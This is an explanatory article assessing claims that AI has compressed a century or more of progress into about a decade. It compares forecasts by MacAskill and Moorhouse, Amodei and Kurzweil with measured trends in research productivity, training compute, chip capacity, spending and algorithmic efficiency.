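# Has AI compressed centuries of change into a decade? Measuring the pace of AI progress from 2017 to 2025 and since

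## The claim that AI has packed centuries of change into a decade

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines to do mental tasks that people otherwise do, such as translating a letter, proving a theorem or writing a program. The field is about seventy years old. Most of the systems the public knows by name are much younger and descend from the transformer, a design that researchers, mostly at Google, published in 2017. AI has advanced so quickly since then that a number of writers have described the change as a century of progress, or several centuries, in about ten years.

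People often confuse two versions of this claim. The first is that the years since 2017 have already contained a century or more of change. Someone can reject that and still believe the second, which is that AI will cause such a compression later, usually once it can do the work of human researchers.

### Who makes the claim

The best-known statements of this claim are forecasts. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) says that advanced AI will probably fit into ten years everything that science and engineering would produce by 2125 at the last century's average pace. If the century that began in 1925 had gone ten times faster, astronauts would have walked on the moon in mid-1929. A summary of the paper from Forethought, their research group, adds that the acceleration "may well begin before the decade is out", which implies that it had not already happened.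 MacAskill, a philosopher, went further in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, and spoke of many centuries or even 1,000 years in a decade.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, limits his best-known version of the claim to biology and medicine. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he expects 50 to 100 years of progress in those fields in the 5 to 10 years after the arrival of "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and able to work alone for days or weeks. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a much larger forecast early this century in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He predicted that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of progress when he was writing.

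AI researchers are divided. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed them on the argument that, if AI did nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The typical respondent gave roughly even odds that this argument is broadly correct. The median researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive progress within two years of machines outperforming people at every task, and an 80% chance within thirty years.

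Claims that the compression is already happening are newer and looser. Carl Franzen's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (VentureBeat, 2026) covers ten days of November 2026 but lists achievements without measuring a rate. In those days, AI systems helped to produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and several other results, including a still contested theory of quantum gravity. *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) counts "twenty-six thousand years of waiting" that ended, or may have ended, within nineteen months. This total doesn't measure progress, because it adds up years that overlap. A hundred problems left open for the same fifty years would count as 5,000 years of waiting, even though perhaps hardly anyone was working on most of them. The nineteen months before the end of November 2026 also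 go back only to the spring of 2025, so the figure has little bearing on the period from 2017.

For that period, searches for a defence of the backward-looking version with measurements found none.

People felt that change was accelerating long before modern AI. In a Wall Street Journal column, *The Ten-Year Century*, Hayes and Malone (2009) wrote that mass migrations, economic cycles and changes in family structure, which used to take generations, now took years. Their evidence, repeated on the pastoral website Keep Believing in *The Ten-Year Century* (2009), was a list of events since 2000: three economic bubbles, three market crashes, a devastating terrorist attack, two wars and an influenza pandemic. A columnist in 1920 could have made an equally alarming list for the previous ten years. In the mid-2010s, another writer looked back on the arrival of Facebook, Twitter and Uber in Kellogg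 Insight's *How the Wormhole Decade Changed the World* and called the rate of social change "unprecedented in human history". The American historian Henry Adams was already trying to calculate the acceleration in the early twentieth century, according to The American Interest's *Wild Decade Ahead* (2010). He remembered wooden navies and lived long enough to go to the movies. Because people in earlier periods also felt that change was accelerating, a widespread sense of acceleration is weak evidence that the years after 2017 were special.

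### From the transformer to coding agents, 2017 to 2025

*Attention Is All You Need* introduced the transformer in June 2017. The transformer is a kind of neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers. The network makes a prediction about an example, an algorithm measures the error and adjusts each number slightly to reduce it, and the cycle repeats over a vast number of examples. Before the transformer, the leading language networks mostly read a sentence one word at a time. A transformer processes all the words together during training, so developers could spread the work over many chips and build far larger networks. After three and a half days of training on eight processors, the largest version in the paper beat every earlier system on a standard English-to-German translation test.

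In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a transformer trained on web pages to predict the next word. Given an opening sentence, GPT-2 could write several paragraphs of plausible prose, though it easily drifted off topic; MacAskill and Moorhouse call the best models of that year "barely coherent". GPT-3 followed in 2020 with more than a hundred times as many adjustable numbers. It could learn a task from a few examples in the user's request, without retraining. For instance, given an invented word and its definition, it could use the word in a sensible sentence.

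ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, owed much to another kind of training, called reinforcement learning. A model makes an attempt and receives a score, and the training algorithm then makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI derived the scores for ChatGPT from people's judgements about which of several answers was best. The resulting program could hold a conversation, so someone with no technical knowledge could ask for a letter to a landlord, complain that it sounded stiff and get a friendlier one. In Huxiu's *人工智能八十年进化史* (2026), a Chinese history of eighty years of AI, Havenlon Labs argues that ChatGPT was important because it put abilities that had accumulated over decades into the hands of non-specialists.

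GPT-4, released in March 2023, passed a simulated bar exam, the test that American lawyers take to get a licence, but it could not yet handle harder science. One benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models) for this is GPQA, which consists of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, the best models of early 2023 did little better than random guessing on GPQA, but by 2025 the best models outscored experts who had, or were working towards, a doctorate in the subject.

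A good part of that gain came from reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI released the first, a preview of its model o1, in September 2024. The company reported that o1 solved an average of 74% of the problems in a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, its main model without this training.

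Coding agents came next. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can open files, run commands, read the results and decide what to do next. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI followed with Codex in May. A programmer could now give an agent a bug report and have it find the faulty lines, change them, run the tests and try again after a failure. In *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, the business professor Ethan Mollick (2026) recalls that with the chatbots of early 2024 he would have had to guide each step of making a set of charts. In October 2026 he gave an agent a couple of sentences of suggestions, and it did in minutes what would have taken him hours.

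Any count that starts in 2017 credits these eight years with some of the work of earlier decades. The history on Huxiu makes this point about AlexNet, the network that won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012. AlexNet relied on a training method from the 1980s, a huge collection of labelled pictures and graphics chips that companies had built for other purposes, so its success was less sudden than it looked.

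### Capability, technology and social life

That chronology covers only AI capability, meaning what the models can do. The claim of a compressed century could also be about technology as a whole or about social life, and it is stronger for some of these than for others.

AI has not existed as a field for a century, so there is no historical yardstick for "a century of progress" in AI capability. Its recent pace can still be compared with its pace a few years earlier, and Anthropic's safety policy includes a comparison of this kind. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company's threshold for "dramatic" acceleration is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, provided that the gain plausibly comes from AI doing the research. Cotra, who works at the evaluation group METR, thinks Anthropic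 has already crossed this threshold. Even a clear doubling would not show what caused the earlier gains. Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, ask whether the recent acceleration is "a change in kind or a change in budget", and suspect that benchmark curves cannot settle the question. A curve steepens in the same way whether companies get results sooner by spending ten times as much or by having a better idea.

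MacAskill and Moorhouse use "technological progress" very broadly, to cover new technologies, feats of engineering, scientific breakthroughs and other intellectual advances. Their list for the last hundred years includes penicillin, jet aircraft, the atomic bomb, the structure of DNA, the digital computer, high-yield crops and the internet. Comparable advances from 2017 to 2025 include mRNA vaccines, AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, and language models. These are large advances, but far too few to make a second list of that length. An article from the IMF (2025) that December described AI's contribution to productivity as modest so far, but predicted that its effect would arrive faster than that of steam or electricity did. New technology can take decades to show up in output, so the modest contribution does not refute the forecasts, but it does count against the claim that a century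 of progress has already happened.

Social life is harder still to measure, and it may have changed fastest well in the past. Phil (2014), writing on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, chose 1900 to 1950 as the half-century that most changed how Americans lived, since it brought radio, telephones, indoor plumbing, refrigerators, cars and aeroplanes. Technology can also speed up while social life keeps changing at its old pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this in their accelerated decade, because faster invention does not make people think or deliberate faster. They compare it to living through the last century's inventions while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

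### The speed-up factor and its baseline

A single number makes these claims comparable. The speed-up factor is the rate of progress in one period divided by the rate in a stated baseline period. If the baseline rate counts as one year of progress per year, then

speed-up factor = years' worth of progress ÷ years it took.

Fitting a century of change into a decade requires a speedup by a factor of 10. For the backward-looking claim about 2017 to 2025, the factor is 12.5, because that period is only eight years. "Centuries" means at least two, which raises the factor to at least 25 (200 ÷ 8).

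The size of the speed-up depends as much on the baseline as on the progress itself. Kurzweil's forecast of 20,000 years of progress in one century is 200 times the pace of about the year 2000. In *The Singularity*, an Edge talk from the same period, he estimated that the whole twentieth century amounted to only 25 years of change at that pace. The same forecast is therefore 800 times the average pace of the twentieth century. A decade at two and a half times the pace of 2000 would contain as much change as that entire century. MacAskill, setting out the case against his own view on 80,000 Hours, described progress over the last hundred years as very stable, which is incompatible with Kurzweil's estimate. If progress was that stable, it would hardly matter which decade of that century served as the baseline.

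Almost any modern decade looks extremely fast when compared with the distant past. Max Roser points out on Our World in Data (2023) that technology changed extremely slowly for most of the human past, so a Stone Age baseline would give a huge speedup for the 1950s as well as the 2020s. Measuring over a short window can also inflate the speedup. Franzen suggests on VentureBeat that a landmark conjecture used to be resolved perhaps once a decade. By that standard, one landmark in ten days is a speedup by a factor of 365, which would shrink quickly if no others followed in the next few months.

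| Claim | What speeds up | Baseline | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hayes and Malone | Social life since 2000 | Earlier generations, no dates given | About 10 |
| Kurzweil | Technology, 2000 to 2100 | Pace of about 2000 | 200 |
| The same forecast, using the reckoning on Edge | Technology, 2000 to 2100 | Average of the twentieth century | 800 |
| Amodei | Biology and medicine after powerful AI | Human biologists without AI | About 10 |
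| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Technology at large, in future | Average of the last century | 10 or more |
| Backward-looking version | Often unstated, 2017 to 2025 | Usually unstated | 12.5 or more |
| Anthropic's threshold, in Cotra | AI capability | Fastest sustained pace before AI helped much | 2 |

The answer can also depend on the unit used to measure progress, because so much in AI grows exponentially. A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same number in every equal period of time. For example, something with a doubling time of one year grows from 1 to 256 in eight years. Its curve looks almost flat and then rises steeply on an ordinary graph, but it is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps up the axis represent equal multiplications (1, 10, 100, 1,000).

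Whether a quantity that doubles every year has sped up depends on the measure. If it starts at 1 unit, it gains 1 unit in the first year and 128 in the eighth, so its yearly gain has grown by a factor of 128 while its doubling time has stayed the same. Measured by absolute gains, every exponential growth trend shows record acceleration in its latest year, even if its growth rate has been constant for decades. Doubling time is a stricter measure. If it falls from twelve months to four, growth has sped up by a factor of 3, and the line on a logarithmic graph bends upwards at the date of the change.

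## Theoretical arguments that a century of progress could fit into ten years

Anyone who forecasts a tenfold speed-up needs a theory of what makes technology advance. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, has the most detailed one. It treats progress as the output of research effort and works out how much extra effort it would take to fit a century of progress into a decade. Amodei argues from his experience in biology. Kurzweil extrapolates from history, and his is the only theory of the three that makes a prediction about 2017 to 2025.

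### The arithmetic of a century in ten years

Economists usually track technology through total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. If a bakery with the same staff and ovens bakes 101 loaves for every 100 it baked last year, its TFP has risen by 1%. At 1% a year, TFP grows to about 2.7 times its starting level in a century (1.01^100). Reaching that level in ten years would take growth of about 10.5% a year. The bakery would go from 100 loaves to 270 in a decade with the same staff and ovens.

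Fitting two centuries of progress into ten years would require growth of about 22% a year. The backward-looking claim implies growth of about 13% a year from 2017 to 2025, but official statistics show nothing close to that.

### From human researchers to AI researchers

To convey what a tenfold speedup would feel like, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a century of events compressed into ten years. About 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis. They base their reasons for expecting such a decade on growth rates.

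MacAskill and Moorhouse put the growth of human research effort at about 4% a year. They measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers, working remotely, who could make the same contribution. On the trends of early 2025, the computing power available for running models was growing 2.5-fold a year, and models of a given quality were becoming about ten times cheaper to run each year. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (pieces of words) in late 2022, and less than three years later a better model cost about 4 cents. Together, the two trends mean that companies could run 25 times (2.5 × 10) as many equally good AI researchers each year as the year before.

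Growth that fast makes little difference while AI does a tiny share of research. Suppose AI systems do the work of 1,000 researchers, and there are about ten million human researchers. A year later the AI systems do the work of 25,000, which is still negligible. After two years they do the work of 625,000, and after three, 15.6 million, which is more than all the human researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this crossover "parity", the point at which AI systems can collectively do almost all the mental work of research. They think parity is likely within two decades and possible within a few years.

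They also say that AI effort is growing 600 times as fast as human effort, a figure they get by dividing 2,400% by 4%. On their estimates, AI effort doubles about 4.6 times a year and human effort doubles about once every 18 years, so comparing doubling times gives a smaller but still very large ratio of about 80.

Growth after parity matters more. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative case, power shortages have stopped training runs from growing, and AI effort increases only fivefold a year, which still multiplies it by about ten million over ten years. In their aggressive case, AI systems also improve the algorithms behind their successors, which then make further improvements. Effort keeps growing 25-fold a year and ends the decade 100 trillion times larger. They put the odds of such a feedback loop at roughly even. AI companies have since begun to measure how much their models speed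 up AI research.

The ten years that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe begin soon after parity. They state in a footnote that they do not mean "the coming decade from 2025", and they allow a few years for extra research to turn into technology. Their argument therefore gives no reason to expect a century of progress between 2017 and 2025, when people still did nearly all research.

### Ideas get harder to find

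The main counter-argument is that each new advance takes more research than the last. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) define the growth rate as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. For the American economy as a whole, they measure growth by total factor productivity (TFP). They estimate the number of researchers by dividing spending on research and other intellectual property by the earnings of highly educated workers.

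This effective number of researchers has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, yet TFP growth has fallen somewhat. Research productivity has therefore dropped by a factor of 41, or about 5% a year. At that rate, a country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017).

Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in individual fields. Chipmakers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years for nearly half a century, but each doubling came to need more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year in improving crop yields and at a similar rate in reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease. It also fell in more than 85% of the companies they examined, although they consider those data weaker. The economy-wide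 figure, which includes new industries, fell too, so new industries did not make up for the decline in old ones.

Most of the 41-fold drop reflects the increase in the number of researchers. The data show that research effort soared while growth did not, which could be because problems got harder or because the extra researchers added little. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that about half of the apparent waste from adding researchers is due to a fall in their average ability as the profession expanded. Average ability wouldn't fall this way if the added researchers were copies of a good AI model.

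Falling research productivity need not end growth either, as the essay *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* argues. Growth continues as long as effort rises fast enough to compensate, which is what happened for most of the last century. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept the findings of Bloom and colleagues and build them into their own formula:

growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 × A^(−2.4)

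S is research effort, A is the level of technology as measured by TFP, and α is a constant. The exponent 0.75 accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, so doubling research effort speeds up progress by a factor of only about 1.7. The exponent −2.4 means that ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Each time technology doubles, the same effort produces progress about 5.3 times more slowly. If effort grows by 4% a year, technology growth settles at 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4 = 1.25% a year, which is the baseline for normal progress.

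With no diminishing returns, ten times the effort would bring ten times the progress. Because researchers duplicate some of each other's work, the effort needed rises to 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5 times. If effort jumped by that much and then stayed level, progress would start at ten times its normal pace but slow to two and a half times within a decade, as the easier ideas ran out. The decade would produce about 46 years of progress at the normal pace. To sustain the tenfold pace, effort would also have to grow by 40% a year, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade and by about 620 in total. In practice effort would build up gradually, so MacAskill and Moorhouse settle on about one doubling a year, or roughly a thousandfold increase in ten years.

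| Research effort over ten years | Multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Needed if there were no diminishing returns | 10 |
| Needed to start at a tenfold pace, given duplication | 21.5 |
| Needed to hold that pace as ideas get harder to find | 620 to 1,000 |
| Needed with their allowance for experiments and equipment | 10,000 |
| Projected after parity, conservative case | 10 million |
| Projected after parity, aggressive case | 100 trillion |

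They calculate that in the conservative case, a decade would bring more than 300 years of normal progress. Their closing summary gives the conservative increase in effort as ten-billion-fold, while in their table it is ten-million-fold, but even the smaller increase far exceeds the 10,000-fold they need.

The margin is so large that the exact growth rates hardly matter. The conclusion depends much more on whether AI can replace researchers outright, because a tool that makes every scientist twice as productive gives only a single boost, like doubling the number of scientists once. It also depends on research effort continuing to produce technology when there is millions of times more of it. The American data cover a 23-fold rise in effort, so the forecast applies the formula far outside the range economists have observed.

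### Waiting for experiments

A bacterial culture takes days to grow no matter how many AI researchers are working. Drug trials take years, and new materials have to be made in a furnace. The formula above treats research as thought alone, so it leaves out these physical steps.

MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore try a version in which research effort is C^0.7 × P^0.3, where C is mental labour and P is physical labour and equipment. The 0.7 comes from labour's share of research spending in the United States. If P doesn't grow, the method that gave 620 gives about 7,400, so they allow for 10,000.

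This version assumes that more thinking can always make up for a shortage of laboratories. MacAskill and Moorhouse drop that assumption in another footnote, where AI researchers first do all the work that can proceed in parallel and then have to wait for experiments that can only happen one after another. The pace of progress then rises with the logarithm of effort, so ten million times the effort speeds it up only about 13-fold. They concede that "the case no longer seems clear", especially once ideas also get harder to find. The 13-fold speed-up also applies only when effort reaches the full ten million times. If effort climbs to that level steadily over the ten years, the average speed-up is about 7-fold, which yields less than a century of progress even if ideas get no harder to find.

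The choice between these two models matters more than any other number in the argument, and nobody has the data to settle it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. They argue that if laboratory time is scarce, AI systems could put the equivalent of millions of years of thought into designing the most informative experiments. The systems could also reanalyse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, has already predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratory methods would have needed about 80 years to match what it did in one year. However, they note that AlphaFold mostly predicts a protein's final shape and doesn't fully explain how the protein folds or behaves.

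They also reply that not every field has to speed up. Mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could advance much faster while particle physics is held up until a new accelerator is built, and the average might still be ten times faster. This reply is weaker if TFP is the measure, as they partly acknowledge, because a field that becomes hugely productive often shrinks as a share of the economy. American farming did, and it now accounts for less than 1% of national output. Mathematics could therefore make a century of progress in a decade while TFP grew by far less than 10.5% a year. Inventions also have to spread, which the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan expect to happen slowly.

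### Amodei's compressed twenty-first century

Amodei's 2024 essay centres on physical limits. He imagines millions of copies of a powerful AI working at 10 to 100 times human speed, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and asks what would still hold them back. He argues that more intelligence stops helping when something else is scarce, just as an air force short of planes gains nothing from another pilot.

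Amodei lists five such constraints. The outside world moves at its own speed, so an experiment on mice can go no faster than the animals' biology allows. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where there are more theories than accelerators can test. Some systems, such as three bodies orbiting one another, are too chaotic to predict far ahead. People impose limits through laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials. The laws of physics also set limits, such as how many transistors fit on a chip. Amodei thinks AI would gradually find ways around many of these constraints, but never around the laws of physics.

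For biology, Amodei still guesses at a speed-up of ten times or more. He estimates that more than half of all progress in the field comes from perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things. One of his examples is CRISPR, a gene-editing method derived from a bacterial immune system. Biologists had known about that system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes, a delay better explained by a lack of insight than a lack of equipment. Amodei adds that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck, and that scientists could pursue many of them in parallel.

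CRISPR is a favourable example because what scientists lacked was an idea. More intelligence would have saved less time in a field where scientists spent those 25 years waiting for an instrument or the results of a long study. Amodei partly accepts this. He is very sceptical that biology could fit 100 years of progress into one, since some experiments have to follow others and many fail at first. But he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years if enough work can run in parallel.

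Amodei argues that clinical trials take so long largely because most new drugs barely work. Researchers need thousands of patients to detect a small benefit and weigh it against side effects. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months because they worked so well. If AI designs drugs with effects that strong, he expects each one to take about a year from start to finish, with many in development at once. If its drugs are only slightly better than today's, the trials will still be long.

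Amodei expects a compressed century in biology and medicine, but MacAskill and Moorhouse place drug development among the fields that would speed up least. Other readers think he is too cautious about AI itself. *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a commentary on LessWrong, objects that he gives no reason why AI should stop at roughly the level of the best humans. It also quotes his answer from a footnote, which is that AI will keep getting smarter but constraints other than intelligence will limit what that achieves. His figure of 50 to 100 years of progress therefore depends mostly on how long he thinks experiments have to take. In 2024 he thought that AI powerful enough to begin this acceleration could arrive in 2026 at the earliest.

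### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil thinks progress has been accelerating since life began, so his argument needs no such starting point. According to the law of accelerating returns, which he set out in 2001, each stage of evolution or technology supplies better tools for creating the next. For instance, engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. If computing power depends on accumulated knowledge, and knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power, both grow exponentially. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself rises.

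Kurzweil's best evidence is a graph of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The computing speed that $1,000 could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He extended the pattern to technology in general, estimating that the rate of progress doubles about every decade. On that view, the progress that would take a century at the 2001 pace would instead take 25 years.

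For technology in general, Kurzweil relied on milestones such as the first cells, the Cambrian burst of new animal forms, the appearance of *Homo sapiens*, fire, the wheel and the World Wide Web. The gaps between them shrink from billions of years to a few years. But these events can't be measured in a common unit, and the biologist PZ Myers objected that Kurzweil had picked many of the early ones arbitrarily. Kurzweil responded by plotting milestones from 15 lists compiled by others, and these also fell along a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales.

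That means one man's taste can't be the whole explanation, but everyone who makes such a list remembers recent events in more detail. The lists count thousands of improvements to stone tools as a single entry, the same as the Web. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, pointed out that the acceleration on this kind of graph seems to peak at whatever date the graph is drawn.

The physicist Theodore Modis, who has also studied historical milestones, disputes the extrapolation in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012). He argues that natural growth follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then slows as it nears a ceiling. By the time an S-curve falls visibly below the matching exponential (by 15%, on his definition), it has reached about 13% of its ceiling and has only a sevenfold increase left. Kurzweil agrees that any one technology follows an S-curve, but expects a new technology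 to take over each time, as transistors did from vacuum tubes. Modis replies that the whole chain follows a larger S-curve. He may be right, but the ceiling is hard to estimate from early data. When he fitted a curve to 2,000 years of world population, the uncertainty in its ceiling was as much as 75% either way.

Kurzweil's law does at least cover the years from 2017 to 2025. If the pace of progress doubled every decade from 2000, those eight years contained about 35 years of progress at the 2000 pace. Kurzweil equates the whole twentieth century with 25 years at the 2000 pace, so the eight years would equal nearly 140 years at that century's average pace. That is a speed-up factor of about 17, which would be more than enough to make the backward-looking claim true.

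The forecasts that came with the law have done badly. Modis reports in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that an exponential trend in milestones predicted new ones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none appeared. Someone who counted the deep-learning breakthroughs of the 2010s as milestones might judge the forecast differently. The forecast for computing power is less open to dispute. In 2001 Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy the processing power of a human brain, which he put at 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, by about 2023. According to the blog post *Halfway to the Singularity*, his own later data show that $1,000 bought only about a hundredth of that in 2023.

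## Counts of inputs: computing power, money and algorithmic efficiency

The price of computing power fell more slowly than Kurzweil predicted, but AI companies made up for it by buying more chips and running them for longer. Their researchers also learned to get more out of each calculation. These inputs are easier to measure than progress, and most of them have grown exponentially since well before 2017.

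### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Companies often keep it secret, so most published figures are estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two main methods for estimating training compute.

One method estimates training computation from the hardware used. OpenAI reported that training its image model ImageGPT took about 2,500 chip-days on V100 chips, each of which can do up to 125 trillion operations a second. Chips in large training runs usually reach only 30% to 50% of their top speed because they spend time waiting for data. At 30%, training took 8.1 × 10^21 operations (2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 125 trillion × 0.3).

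The other method counts the operations from the model's design:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens processed

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network. For each token, making a prediction takes two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out the corrections to the parameters takes four more, for a total of six. A more detailed version of this count gives about 7 × 10^18 operations for training the original 2017 transformer.

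Epoch AI expects its best estimates to be within a factor of 3 of the truth and its most speculative ones, such as the one for GPT-4, to be within a factor of 31. Errors that large can make a comparison between two models unreliable, but they matter less for a trend across many models.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026), the training compute of the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months and increasing 10,000-fold in total. Growth was almost as fast before then. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier estimate that training compute had doubled about every six months, or quadrupled each year, since the start of deep learning. The doubling time has therefore shortened by a factor of only about 1.2.

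The largest training run in Epoch AI's mid-2026 overview was still the one for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025. It took about 5 × 10^26 operations, some 70 million times as many as the original transformer. If training compute had kept growing fivefold a year, there would have been a much larger run by the following summer. Either growth has slowed or companies haven't disclosed their biggest runs. Counts of final training runs also miss a lot of computing. According to Epoch AI, media reports suggest that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments.

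Most of the growth in training compute came from bigger budgets. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a leading model has risen 3.5-fold a year, while AI chips' performance per dollar has improved 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Together, these account for all of the fivefold annual growth in compute (3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2), and money contributed about three quarters of it on a logarithmic scale. Franco and colleagues' suspicion that recent progress reflects "a change in budget" is therefore largely right for training compute.

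Some of the money paid for longer runs, which Epoch AI credits with about a third of the growth since 2018. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because better chips and methods arrive in the meantime. On current trends, the largest runs will reach that limit around 2027.

### Chips, agents and spending

Training is only one use of AI chips, so chip sales are a broader measure of computing power. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimate that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, it grew about sixfold. The doubling time has therefore lengthened from about four and a half months to about nine. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI notes that they aren't statistically significant and may reflect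 a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

The largest machines have grown at a similar pace. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 systems from 2019 to 2025 and finds that performance doubled every nine months, while cost and electricity use doubled every year. The leading system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips and drew as much power as 250,000 households. By November 2026 the largest known data centre had the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip.

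The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while the number of operations per second that the chips can perform grew 2.6-fold, according to Li (2026) in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Li's measure of capacity also includes how quickly chips can fetch data from memory and pass it to one another, because this affects an agent's speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed that the computing power available for running models would grow only 2.5-fold a year. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the chips produced over the following two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable models of October 2026. The upper end of that range exceeds the number of workers in the United States.

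Prices allow a rare comparison with earlier technologies. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch's researchers found this to be faster than the equivalent fall for any other transformative technology. Cheaper models make existing abilities far more widely affordable but don't create new ones.

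Spending has also risen steeply. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies would put almost $700 billion into AI that year. Part of that money goes on leases and power contracts for future data centres, so the total overstates the computing power the companies gained in 2026.

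### How researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a model needs to reach a given level of performance. If a model from 2022 matches one from 2018 with an eighth of the compute, the requirement has halved three times in four years. Exact matches are rare, so Ho and colleagues fitted a formula to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023.

They started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data:

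L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

L is the loss (the average error in predicting text), N is the number of parameters, and D is the amount of data. E is the error that no model could remove, and the other letters are fitted constants. Larger models and more data both reduce the loss, but with diminishing returns.

Ho and colleagues then added time. They replaced N and D with "effective" values that grow exponentially with the year of publication, Y:

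effective N = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀))

effective D = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Y₀ is a reference year. If a is positive, a newer model performs as though it were larger than it is. If b is positive, it performs as though it had been trained on more data than it was. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the two rates add, and the compute needed to reach a fixed loss halves every ln 2 ÷ (a + b) years.

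Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula and tested each one on models left out of the fit. Their preferred version gave a halving time of about eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is nearly a threefold gain each year and implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, though the data contain no direct example of a gain that large. Actual compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, and they attribute 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance to this growth.

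They also tested whether efficiency began to improve faster at some point between 2016 and 2020. The halving time was clearly shorter after the start of 2017 than before, but other cut-off years made little difference. They saw no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, though their data were too sparse to rule out a smaller one.

### Higher estimates

Later estimates are mostly higher. A post in Epoch AI's newsletter compares the first result with estimates by Scher (2025), by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), and by Ho and colleagues in a second study (2025). The central figures range from 3-fold to 20-fold a year. The post's author guesses 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold, but admits that arbitrary factors might affect the guess.

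The gap exists partly because the 2024 study counts only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, while the others also capture some of the gains from later stages. One such stage, the training of reasoning models, brought a roughly tenfold gain on some mathematics and science benchmarks. Companies publish little about the compute they use in these later stages, so nobody has a reliable trend for them.

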